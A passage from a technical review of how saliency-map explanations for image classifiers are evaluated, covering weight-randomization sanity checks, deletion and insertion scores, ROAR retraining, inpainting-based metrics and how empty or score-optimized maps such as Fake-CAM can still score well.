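| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Adding noise does not depend on the model, and it improves the edge map's result even more than the explanation map's. The gain is therefore cosmetic, and the noise makes the map harder to read. Blurring can make a method appear worse while letting a reader see more, because removing speckle can uncover a pattern that survives randomization, which raises SSIM.

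Changing the similarity measure doesn't solve the problem. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for the Spearman correlation and for the mean squared error between maps rescaled to an average square of 1. With that scaling, the error between two unrelated maps with means near zero is about 2. In their experiments, the errors for the gradient and Integrated Gradients were close to 2.

Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so the gradient method may do well on the weight randomization test partly because its maps are noisy. The test can't distinguish this effect from a real response to the weights. In the 2023 version of the paper, Binder and colleagues add that tuning an explanation method on this test may lead to choosing a noisier one.

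### What survives when the top layers are random

Randomizing the top layers leaves the lower layers unchanged. Binder and colleagues write the network as $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the randomized upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, neither does $f$, whatever the weights of $g$. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel no importance before or after randomization.

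They showed this on VGG-16 by randomizing everything above layer 12 with five different sets of weights. In the LRP maps, skin, grass and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant each time, while the outline of a fish and a golf ball still stood out.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives signals from a strong group of $n_L$ units and a weak group of $n_S$ units, and every strong signal is at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most

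$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

This is about 3 per cent for $K=10$ and groups of equal size, and only about 9 per cent with nine times as many weak units. The regions that produced strong signals in the trained layers are therefore likely to dominate the map even when the top layers are random.

Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because their skip connections carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with the original scores, and the LRP map barely changed. A completely different map would have misrepresented the network, since most of it was still the same.

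A contradiction between two tests prompted this work. Guided Backpropagation and LRP do badly when a network's top layers are randomized, but they did well when parts of the picture were hidden. In that second test, Binder and colleagues used 1,000 photographs and three networks, blurred the 30 patches that each map ranked highest, and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. It fell considerably further with Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients.

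This doesn't settle which test is right. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that covering patches produces unnatural pictures and that the result depends on what the patches are covered with. The shape of a map can also affect removal scores. Binder and colleagues' argument explains why a faithful map should keep some similarity, but not why it should hardly change. The top layers determine whether the network answers "panda" or "busby", yet Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same map for both answers in the experiment by Nie and colleagues.

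### The same method can pass on one task and fail on another

A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may respond to it because there is nothing else in the picture. The two networks' saliency maps can then look alike even if the explanation method works perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of task therefore confounds the weight randomization test. Photographs with one object in the middle could have a similar effect.

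They designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on a feature that a random network would not be expected to single out. In one, they removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. For whole digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network. In another, they placed a rectangle, a circle or nothing beside a digit and trained two networks, one to identify the added shape and one to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99 per cent accuracy. In the examples shown, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that each network needed for its task.

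They also put two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side in random order, and only one of them determined the label. A network trained on these pairs was right about 77 per cent of the time. With both methods, its maps highlighted only the relevant photograph, while the maps of a random network and of a network not trained on the pairs highlighted both photographs.

Guided Backpropagation thus passes the test on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, but this evidence is enough to show that the method's output sometimes depends on what a network has learned. This is compatible with the panda experiment if training on the pairs changed which features the convolutional layers pass on, since Guided Backpropagation does respond to those layers. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that if both methods pass once the task is well chosen, the test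 may be too easy to help anyone choose between them.

The verdict also depends on the network being explained. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the tests to networks that locate objects in a picture, and singles out one detector, EfficientDet-D0, for high-quality explanations that pass.

### Two repaired versions of the weight test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023) introduced two modifications of the weight test, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) examined them in more detail. The modifications address three faults: how testers rescale maps, the order in which they randomize layers, and the advantage noisy maps have.

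Adebayo and colleagues rescaled each map by its extreme values, so one outlier can change all the other rescaled values. If the largest value in a positive map doubles, the others halve. Hedström and colleagues instead divide each map by the square root of its average squared value, as Binder and colleagues recommended. A single pixel usually affects this divisor much less. Hedström and colleagues also keep the signs, except in methods where the sign is unrelated to importance.

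They randomize from the bottom layer up to disrupt the whole computation from the start. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, accuracy fell to chance after one layer was randomized, whether they started at the top or the bottom, but the maps changed more when they started at the bottom. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z⁺, which had seemed almost unaffected by random top layers, changed noticeably. The differences between methods shrank, though their ranking changed only slightly.

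The smooth version of the test reduces noise by applying SmoothGrad, with 50 noisy copies of the input, to both the trained and the randomized network and comparing the two averaged maps. SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods, meaning that they did worse, but barely changed for Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z⁺. This supports the claim that speckle had improved the gradient's scores. Yet the largest gap between methods only narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise doesn't account for most of it.

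Averaging has drawbacks. It requires many more runs of the network, and the test then evaluates a cleaner map than a user of the raw method would see. It also makes the gradient harder to distinguish from SmoothGrad.

The efficient version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. The tester sorts the values of a map $e$ into 100 bins and computes the entropy $\xi(e)$ of the resulting histogram. She then randomizes the whole network, computes a new map $\hat e$, and scores the relative increase:

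$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. The idea is that a random network gives less certain answers, so its maps should be less orderly. A method that outputs new random noise each time scores close to zero, because the entropy stays about the same. The order of the layers no longer matters, since the tester randomizes them all.

On this version, Hedström and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reversed the original result. Random maps ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes scored slightly below them.

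A histogram also doesn't record where the values are in a map, so shuffling the pixels of every map in the same way would make the maps useless without changing the score. The efficient version removes the advantage of noise, but processing such as squaring a map can still change the score, because it moves values into different bins.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are. Small disturbances to the input or network should barely change a reliable test's results, while severe ones should change them. In all 16 combinations of data, network and explanation methods, one of the repaired versions had the highest reliability score, although many of the differences were within the margin of error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the efficient one. The improvement is modest, and the ranking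 of explanation methods still depends on which version a researcher uses.

### What a pass or a fail justifies

If a method gives the same map for a trained network and a completely randomized one, on a task where the two should rely on different features, that map can't help anyone debug what the trained network has learned. This conclusion is weaker if only the top layers are randomized, the maps show only absolute values, or the image contains only one object, because each of these can keep a faithful map similar after randomization.

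A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative for the task. Binder and colleagues accept the basic requirement but argue that researchers should use it only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods that pass. All ten explanation methods that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree under randomization, so all ten pass by that standard.

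Some researchers still use the amount of change as a score. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten randomly chosen layers and reports one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, treating higher values as evidence that the maps depend on the weights. Noise also raises this score. And because the score uses the absolute correlation, it would be zero, as if nothing had changed, even if randomization reversed the sign of every pixel and turned all the evidence for a class into evidence against it.

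Even a pass-or-fail verdict can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents an image classifier that produces its own explanation maps. After randomization, the cosine similarity between old and new maps was 0.963, which looks like a failure, but the rank correlation was negative and the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two positive maps with little variation. If the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean, two unrelated maps have a cosine of 0.96.

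*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports the reverse pattern for SplitLRP, a new variant of LRP. After the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized, the rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity about 0.99, but SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. A tester who used SSIM alone could have reported that SplitLRP responds clearly to the weights, although the paper describes it as fairly insensitive to them.

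Control comparisons make such numbers easier to interpret. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a weather model and compares the trained model's map with a randomized model's map and with the input. It also compares the maps of two randomized models to show how much similarity remains when neither model has learned anything. For each forecast, it reports the randomized model whose map is closest to the trained model's, so one favorable set of random weights can't produce a pass. *GeoXplain* (2026) runs the weight test on another weather model, Aurora, with five sets of random weights, and treats a pass as necessary for trusting the maps but not as proof that they are scientifically valid.

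## Scores from removing pixels in order of importance

To compute a removal score, the tester removes pixels from a picture in the explanation map's order of importance and records how the network's output changes. The network stays the same, unlike in a randomization test, which changes the network and keeps the picture. Removal scores measure faithfulness more directly than a comparison of the map with a person's drawing does. But the network must classify damaged pictures, and the shape of the damage can affect the output as much as its position.

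### Deletion, insertion and μFidelity

For the deletion score, the tester replaces pixels with a neutral value, such as black or the average colour, one at a time, from the highest ranked by the map to the lowest. After each step she records the network's probability for the class it originally predicted. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities. A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. For the insertion score, she starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

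Suppose the model is $f = 3a + 2b + c + 0d$, all four inputs are 1, and deleting an input sets it to 0. A correct map ranks the inputs a, b, c, d. Deleting them in that order takes the output through 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0. Dividing by 6 and joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

$$\frac14\left(\frac12\cdot 1+\frac12+\frac16+0+\frac12\cdot 0\right)=0.29.$$

The opposite order gives 6, 6, 5, 3 and 0, with an area of 0.71.

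Inserting the inputs in the correct order gives 0, 3, 5, 6 and 6, which also has an area of 0.71. The areas match because restoring the two most important inputs leaves the same picture as deleting the two least important ones, provided the neutral value is the same. *READ* therefore doesn't report deletion from the least important end separately. In a model that only adds up its inputs, the deletion and insertion areas for one map sum to 1, so the two scores always agree.

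In real networks, which are not sums, the deletion and insertion scores can disagree badly. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, compared explanation methods on 3,000 photographs with the classifier VGG-16. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score of the established methods, 0.039, and the worst insertion score, 0.098. Grad-CAM scored 0.102 on deletion and 0.453 on insertion. Many researchers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and call the result faithfulness. The meaning of "deletion" also varies between papers. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) deletes the least important pixels first, so a high deletion score is good there.

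μFidelity doesn't follow the map's order. The tester picks many random sets of pixels $U$, replaces each set with the neutral value to get a picture $x_{-U}$, and correlates the fall in the output with the importance that the map gave to the set:

$$\mu\mathrm{F}=\operatorname{corr}_U\Big(\sum_{i\in U}e_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{-U})\Big)$$

In the example, deleting a and b lowers the output by 5, and deleting c and d lowers it by 1. A map with the values 3, 2, 1, 0 predicts the fall exactly for every pair, so its μFidelity is 1.

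### Which processing steps can change these scores

Deletion and insertion use a map only to put the pixels in order. If $g$ is strictly increasing, then $g(e_i) > g(e_j)$ whenever $e_i > e_j$, so the map $g(e)$ produces the same sequence of damaged pictures as $e$. The network therefore gives the same outputs, and both areas stay the same. For example, cubing the values 3, 2, 1, 0 gives 27, 8, 1, 0, which looks much more concentrated on pixel a, but the deletion score is still 0.29.

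Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, demonstrated this on a picture of a bird. They rescaled one map in several ways that kept the pixels' ranking, so that the highlight ranged from a broad glow to a small spot. All versions had the same deletion and insertion scores. Choosing a more attractive colour scale therefore can't raise these scores, but they also don't measure whether a pixel twice as bright matters twice as much.

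Gomez and colleagues proposed to measure that as well, by correlating each pixel's value in the map with the change in output when the tester deletes or restores that pixel. In the four-input example, this correlation is 1 for the original map and 0.91 for the cubed one. For five established methods on a bird classifier, it was 0.32 to 0.57 during deletion and slightly below zero during insertion. The brightness of these maps therefore contained little reliable information beyond the ranking, at least by this test. μFidelity also uses the map's values, and falls to 0.91 for the cubed map if the tester deletes inputs in pairs.

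Blurring changes the order, so it can change all these scores. Suppose the four inputs lie in a row as c, d, a, b, and the correct map is therefore 1, 0, 3, 2. Replacing each value with the mean of itself and its direct neighbours gives 0.5, 1.3, 1.7, 2.5. The blurred map ranks b above a, and it ranks d, which the model ignores, above c. The deletion area rises from 0.29 to 0.38, which is worse. This map had no noise to remove, but on a noisy map the same blur could restore the right order and improve the score.

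Taking absolute values can also reorder pixels. If pixel d counts against the class with a weight of −1.5, a signed map ranks it last and has a deletion area of 0.10. Without the signs, d ranks above c, and the area rises to 0.24 because deleting d raises the output.

### What missing pixels do to a classifier

Classifiers are usually not trained on photographs with half their pixels blacked out. Gomez and colleagues compared a network's internal representations of 100 gradually masked pictures with those of 500 normal ones. In a two-dimensional plot, the representations were already far from the normal ones when 40 per cent of the picture was masked. They stayed closer when the test started from a blurred picture, as insertion often does.

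*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* uses random masks to show how much such strange pictures can affect a classifier. The networks changed their answers even though most of each photograph was still visible and a person would have recognised the subject. A speckled explanation map produces the same kind of scattered holes, which cover the picture with artificial specks.

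Clustered holes, by contrast, do damage because the surrounding pixels can't make up for a large gap. A black square also adds four straight edges that were not in the photograph. A random blob that lands on the dog can therefore lower the output a lot, even though the map it came from contained no information about the network.

Muzellec and colleagues, who developed the FORGrad filter, used two kinds of random map to measure how much form matters. One had a single smooth blob at a random position, and the other had the same values scattered over the whole picture.

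| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Same values, scattered | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

On deletion, the scattered random map scores within 0.011 of the gradient map. The gradient map leads the random blob by 0.078, but most of that lead comes from the gradient map's speckle, which a tester using only deletion and the blob as a control would miss. Insertion clearly separates the gradient map from both random maps.

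μFidelity also favours scatter. One possible reason is that the random sets of pixels differ in size. The total importance of a set in an evenly scattered map mostly reflects how many pixels the set contains, and deleting more pixels lowers the output more, so the two correlate even though the map is random.

### FORGrad, a filter tuned on the score

FORGrad is the hardest case to classify as cosmetic or real. It writes the gradient as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, discards those finer than a cut-off, and sums the rest. Muzellec and colleagues tuned the cut-off on 1,280 photographs, using insertion minus deletion as the score, and then tested it on other photographs. The table gives this score for a ResNet-50, with the filter applied either to the finished map or to the gradients that go into it.

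| Method | No filter | Finished map filtered | Gradients filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Filtering the finished map accounts for the whole gain for the plain gradient, and for 0.09 of the 0.14 gain for SmoothGrad. Filtering computes no new gradients, so the gain it brings is real only if it makes the information already in the map easier to use.

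There is good evidence that it does. The score doesn't reward smoothness as such, since the random blob does worse than the scattered map. If those two maps stand in for a control before and after smoothing, the control loses about 0.06 while the gradient gains 0.10. Muzellec and colleagues provide supporting evidence that the speckle comes largely from pooling layers, and that gradients predict the network's output nearly as well without the speckle. The speckle also shrank when they replaced max-pooling with average pooling. On a vision transformer, which has no pooling layers, the plain gradient gained little, from 0.09 to 0.10. But SmoothGrad rose from 0.11 to 0.17 on the same transformer, so pooling can't be the whole explanation.

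The separate test photographs show that the tuned cut-off wasn't fitted to quirks of the first 1,280 pictures. But they can't rule out a bias in the score towards maps of a certain coarseness, because that bias would affect new pictures too.

The gain also comes almost entirely from insertion. Muzellec and colleagues repeated the measurement with random noise as the neutral value. Filtering raised the gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but slightly worsened its deletion score, from 0.08 to 0.09. Of the seven gradient-based methods, only Integrated Gradients improved on deletion, by 0.01. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) had already found that an ordinary blur improved insertion and worsened deletion.

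If the filter only put the important pixels in a better order, both scores should normally improve. The split between them makes sense if how the pixels are grouped also matters. A connected patch of a husky on a blank canvas shows fur or an ear, but the same number of scattered pixels shows nothing recognisable. The random blob doesn't benefit from this because it usually lands in the wrong place. A better control would be a smooth map that tends to fall on the object without using the trained network, such as a blurred edge map or a bump in the centre.

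The other scores don't show clearly whether the explanations improved. μFidelity barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39 for the gradient and from 0.45 to 0.44 for SmoothGrad. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the metric's tendency to score finely detailed maps higher, which the results for random maps confirm, so the explanations may have improved even though the score didn't. Stability improved for most methods, but smoothing any two maps tends to make them more alike.

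The most informative control would be to apply the same filter, with its cut-off tuned in the same way, to the gradients of a randomized network. The tester would then use the resulting maps to delete and insert pixels while the trained network classifies the pictures. Muzellec and colleagues filtered maps from a ResNet-50 with randomized weights, but they show the maps without reporting removal scores. Methods that failed the randomization test before filtering still failed it afterwards. Guided Backpropagation is one of these methods, yet its filtered maps score 0.35, well above the filtered gradient's 0.28. A method can therefore do well on insertion minus deletion while revealing little about why the network chose one class over another.

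FORGrad most likely removes real noise from networks with pooling layers, and a reader may well learn more from the filtered maps. But it is unclear how much of the 0.10 gain comes from removing noise, and how much comes from the score being higher for connected patches in the middle of the image. This will stay unclear until someone scores the filtered maps of a randomized network.

### Removing pixels and training again

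Retraining is one way to stop a classifier from failing merely because a picture looks strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced the ROAR (remove and retrain) score for this purpose in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the removed pixels with the average colour in every training and test picture, so the new networks had already been trained on pictures with such gaps.

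After Hooker and colleagues replaced 90 per cent of the pixels at random, the original ResNet-50 correctly classified only 0.5 per cent of photographs from a collection with 1,000 classes. A network retrained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent, not far below the 76.7 per cent of a network with complete pictures. Most of the original drop in accuracy therefore came from the altered pictures being unlike those the network was trained on, rather than from missing information.

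They also checked the idea on invented data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. A deliberately wrong ranking put the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three photograph collections, training five networks for each condition. They included a random ranking and a Sobel edge map as controls. The table shows the networks' accuracy, in per cent, on two of the collections after 90 per cent of the pixels in each image were removed, where lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

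| Ranking | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random pixels | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Sobel edge map | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.4 | 8.3 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all do worse here than ranking pixels at random, and SmoothGrad does worst. On the food pictures, removing the 90 per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranks highest barely reduces the network's accuracy.

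A further experiment by Hooker and colleagues, in which they kept the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them and retrained again, suggests why. Keeping the top 10 per cent of SmoothGrad's ranking gave 83.3 per cent on the food pictures, and keeping the bottom 10 per cent gave 83.1. The bottom pixels in a signed map have the most negative gradients, not the least importance, and may well lie on the same object as the top ones. If so, removing the top 90 per cent would take away the background and leave a useful part of the object. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the removed pixels may also help the retrained network.

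Squaring the finished map supports this reading. Squaring ranks pixels by magnitude regardless of sign, and it moved the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation from below random to slightly above it. The well-known result that common explanations are no better than chance was therefore partly due to ranking pixels by signed value.

### Squaring before the average

The dramatic improvement in the last row of the table has another source. The squared version of SmoothGrad squares the gradients $g_1,\dots,g_n$ from the noisy copies before averaging them. For any pixel,

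$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n g_k^2=\bar g^{\,2}+\operatorname{Var}(g),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. Someone who squares a finished SmoothGrad map gets only $\bar g^{\,2}$, without the variance.

The variance can reverse the order of two pixels. Suppose one has gradients of 3, −3, 3 and −3 on four noisy copies, and another has 1 on all four. A finished SmoothGrad map gives them 0 and 1, squared or not, but squaring before averaging gives 9 and 1. Squaring before averaging is not post-processing, because the variance comes from the network's own gradients, so it could bring a real gain. VarGrad, which keeps only the variance, did about as well as the squared version, with 9.2 per cent on the birds and 15.7 per cent on the food. Hooker and colleagues explain that the average gradient is often small, so the two methods produce nearly the same map.

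Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the picture. They didn't know why. An experiment with random rectangles suggests that large holes alone could explain the success. When Song and colleagues removed 90 per cent of each bird photograph, accuracy was 62 per cent if they removed scattered random pixels and 5 per cent if they removed a random rectangle. The best maps in Hooker and colleagues' experiment reached the same level as the rectangle. The two experiments used different collections of bird photographs, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they show that very low accuracy alone proves little about a map's quality.

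Song and colleagues also measured each map's roughness by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Across methods, roughness accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in retrained accuracy. This doesn't prove that smoothness caused the good scores, since informative maps may be smoother, but blurring the finished maps usually improved their scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect. Its method scored slightly below Grad-CAM on ROAR, possibly because Grad-CAM's maps are smoother, and smoothing the method's own maps closed the gap.

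Neither control in the original benchmark has the right shape to expose this, because random pixels are scattered and a Sobel map is mostly thin lines. A fairer control for squared SmoothGrad would be squared SmoothGrad on a randomized network, which would show how far patches of that shape lower accuracy by themselves. Muzellec and colleagues' results offer some independent support for squaring. It raised insertion minus deletion, which is measured without retraining, from 0.23 to 0.36. But filtering ordinary SmoothGrad raised it to 0.37, so a suitable amount of smoothing did as well on that score.

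ROAR has a second weakness, unrelated to shape. It tests what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the original network used. For example, a faithful map for the classifier that recognises wolves by the snow marks the snow, which the tester then removes. The new network learns to tell the animals apart by their faces and is still accurate, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem. They hope to detect it as a sudden drop in accuracy once all the redundant pixels are gone, which requires testing many levels of removal.

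### More realistic ways to remove pixels

Recent work tries to keep the pictures natural without retraining. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) changes the highlighted pixels slightly, in the direction that most disturbs the network's answer, rather than removing them. It also requires control maps to score worse than real ones. On this measure Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, did better than Grad-CAM, by 0.496 to 0.477. Grad-CAM did better on deletion and insertion. All three gaps were much smaller than the variation between datasets and networks, so the ranking isn't firm on any of these measures.

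*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* uses an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to repaint the area an explanation map highlights. If a network's top prediction is one animal and its second is another, the generator paints the second animal into that area. The map gets credit only if the top prediction then changes to the second animal, not to an unrelated class such as "jigsaw puzzle". This removes many of the accidental successes that scattered holes produce.

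On three convolutional networks, the new score separated real explanation methods from random pixels more clearly than scores based on deletion, blurring or average colour did. On a vision transformer, it did no better than blurring. The older scores had put SmoothGrad first on the convolutional networks, while the new one ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad above it. The paper suggests that strange pictures had raised the older scores for SmoothGrad's scattered highlights.

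The new score also favours certain kinds of map, though. The generator handles isolated pixels badly, so the metric first reduces every map to patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This suits Grad-CAM, which is already coarse, and in effect smooths all the other maps. The metric also multiplies each success by a weight, which is high when the method's new map highlights the repainted area. A map that never changes, such as a bump in the centre, would always get the full weight, and repainting the centre would often replace the main object. The comparison can't detect this problem because its only control is random pixels. In a survey, 22 participants strongly preferred the maps that the new score ranked first, but this is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

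Realistic filling can also fail to remove anything. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used an image generator to repaint the patches that LIME hides. When the mask over three rose hips left traces of their edges visible, the generator painted the rose hips back in. Extending the mask by eight pixels on every side hid the traces, and the network's confidence fell sharply. Simple fills can also stay too close to the original. In a photograph of a sticking plaster, none of eight replacement colours led LIME to rank the plaster first, perhaps because a plaster-shaped patch of plain colour still looks like a plaster.

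The rose hips example suggests that a good generator will restore the picture almost completely when pixels are removed according to a speckled map, because each removed pixel has neighbours that show what belongs there. The output will then hardly fall. Better filling should therefore increase the advantage of maps with connected highlights. Song and colleagues found a sign of this with ROAD, a variant of ROAR that fills gaps by interpolating from surrounding pixels and adding a little noise. Blurring the maps improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons, two more than on ROAR.

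Some current comparisons don't separate the effect of an explanation method from the effect of its filters. *What Pixels Are Enough?* scores several explanation methods for vision transformers by removing pixels, using ROAD among other tests. One method, DAVE, keeps its default processing, a blur followed by an edge-preserving smoothing filter, while the others run in their own standard form. A difference between DAVE and another method could therefore come from the explanation or from the filters. Also scoring DAVE without the filters and the other methods with them would help distinguish the two effects.

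When a network takes its input as a sequence of separate pieces, removed regions can be left out instead of filled in. *READ*, which explains video classifiers, runs its tests both ways, once replacing removed regions with the average of the clip and once leaving them out of the sequence. Leaving them out avoids feeding the network anything artificial, although a much shorter sequence may itself be unusual.

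### Maps built to maximize the score

Natural-looking pictures don't help if a method is optimized for the score directly. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explanation method to order pixels so that it gets good deletion and insertion scores, and reports the best overall difference between the two in its comparison. The method uses the network and may have found the pixels that matter. But its success on those two scores mainly shows that the training worked, and a separate kind of test is needed to show whether it found those pixels.

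Zhang and McMillan deliberately pushed this to an extreme. Their program searches at five nested sizes for the regions that raise the class score most when restored. On VGG-16, its maps reached an insertion score of 0.729, compared with 0.487 for the best established method. But the maps were fragmented patches with no clear relation to the object, and their deletion score, 0.185, was the worst in the comparison. When Zhang and McMillan gave the program an all-black image, it still produced patterns that made convolutional networks predict the requested class in 93 to 100 per cent of cases.

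For each photograph, they then found the internal channels that had supported the network's original answer and switched off enough of them to halve its confidence. Established methods kept 36 to 46 per cent of their insertion score. The optimized maps kept 79 per cent on VGG-16 and 82 per cent on ResNet-50, so with these maps the networks had reached the right answer largely through other channels. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference for any method.

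The optimized maps revealed real ways to get the network to output "husky", but these were not how it had classified the original photograph. A similar check on a vision transformer hid pieces of the input instead of channels. It did not distinguish the optimized maps from those of two ordinary methods. Zhang and McMillan think more natural ways of removing pixels may limit the problem, but they tested only plain and blurred backgrounds.

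## Empty maps, label codes and wrapped models that score well

The optimized maps required a search through the network, and they at least highlighted regions that the network responds to. A good score can take much less effort. Highlighting nearly the whole picture, or giving the same explanation for every picture, is enough for some scores. Encoding the model's answer in the explanation can also produce a good score, as can altering the model and leaving the explanation unchanged.

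### A map that keeps almost the whole picture

Researchers often test Grad-CAM and its relatives, known as class activation maps, by showing the network only what the map highlights. They scale the map to run from 0 to 1, multiply the photograph by it and give the network the product. Let $y$ be the network's confidence in the class on the whole photograph and $o$ its confidence on the product. Average Drop is the mean over many photographs of

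$$100\cdot\frac{\max(0,\;y-o)}{y}$$

and Average Increase is the percentage of photographs for which $o$ is greater than $y$. If the confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop is 25 per cent. If it rises to 0.9, the drop counts as zero and the photograph adds to Average Increase.

Neither score penalizes a map for keeping too much of the picture. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues showed this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) with a deliberately useless map called Fake-CAM. It is 1 everywhere except for one 0 in the top left corner, so the network receives a nearly unchanged photograph. They tested it on 50,000 photographs and six networks. The table gives their results for two of the networks, in per cent.

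| Network and map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 0.01 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 53.52 |
| VGG-16, Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 81.66 |
| ResNet-101, Fake-CAM | 0.36 | 43.98 | 43.66 | 41.64 | 0.01 |
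| ResNet-101, Grad-CAM | 29.38 | 29.35 | 18.66 | 47.47 | 76.40 |
| ResNet-101, Score-CAM | 7.20 | 47.93 | 14.63 | 59.57 | 78.55 |

On VGG-16, Score-CAM had the lowest Average Drop of the real methods, but its 26.13 per cent was still far worse than Fake-CAM's 0.15 per cent. Score-CAM works like Grad-CAM, but weights each internal grid by the network's confidence when its input is the photograph multiplied by that grid.

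Fake-CAM's lead in Average Increase is less consistent. Poppi and colleagues write that it beats the real methods on both scores for every network, but in their table Score-CAM has the higher Average Increase on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. Average Increase counts how often the confidence rises, not by how much. Blacking out one corner pixel changes the confidence very slightly, and probably upwards about as often as downwards, so an empty map should score near 45 per cent.

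Deletion exposes Fake-CAM on all six networks because the deletion score depends on how a map ranks the pixels. Fake-CAM ties all pixels but one, so the order in which they are removed depends on how the program breaks ties. Insertion is a weaker check, since Fake-CAM has a better insertion score than Grad-CAM on VGG-16.

Fake-CAM replaces the explanation, but ordinary post-processing can make a real map more like Fake-CAM's. If a map has the values 0, 1, 2 and 8, the usual rescaling turns them into 0, 0.13, 0.25 and 1. The function tanh, which also keeps positive numbers below 1, gives 0, 0.76, 0.96 and almost exactly 1. The pixels stay in the same order, so deletion and insertion scores don't change, but much more of the photograph now reaches the network, so Average Drop will probably fall.

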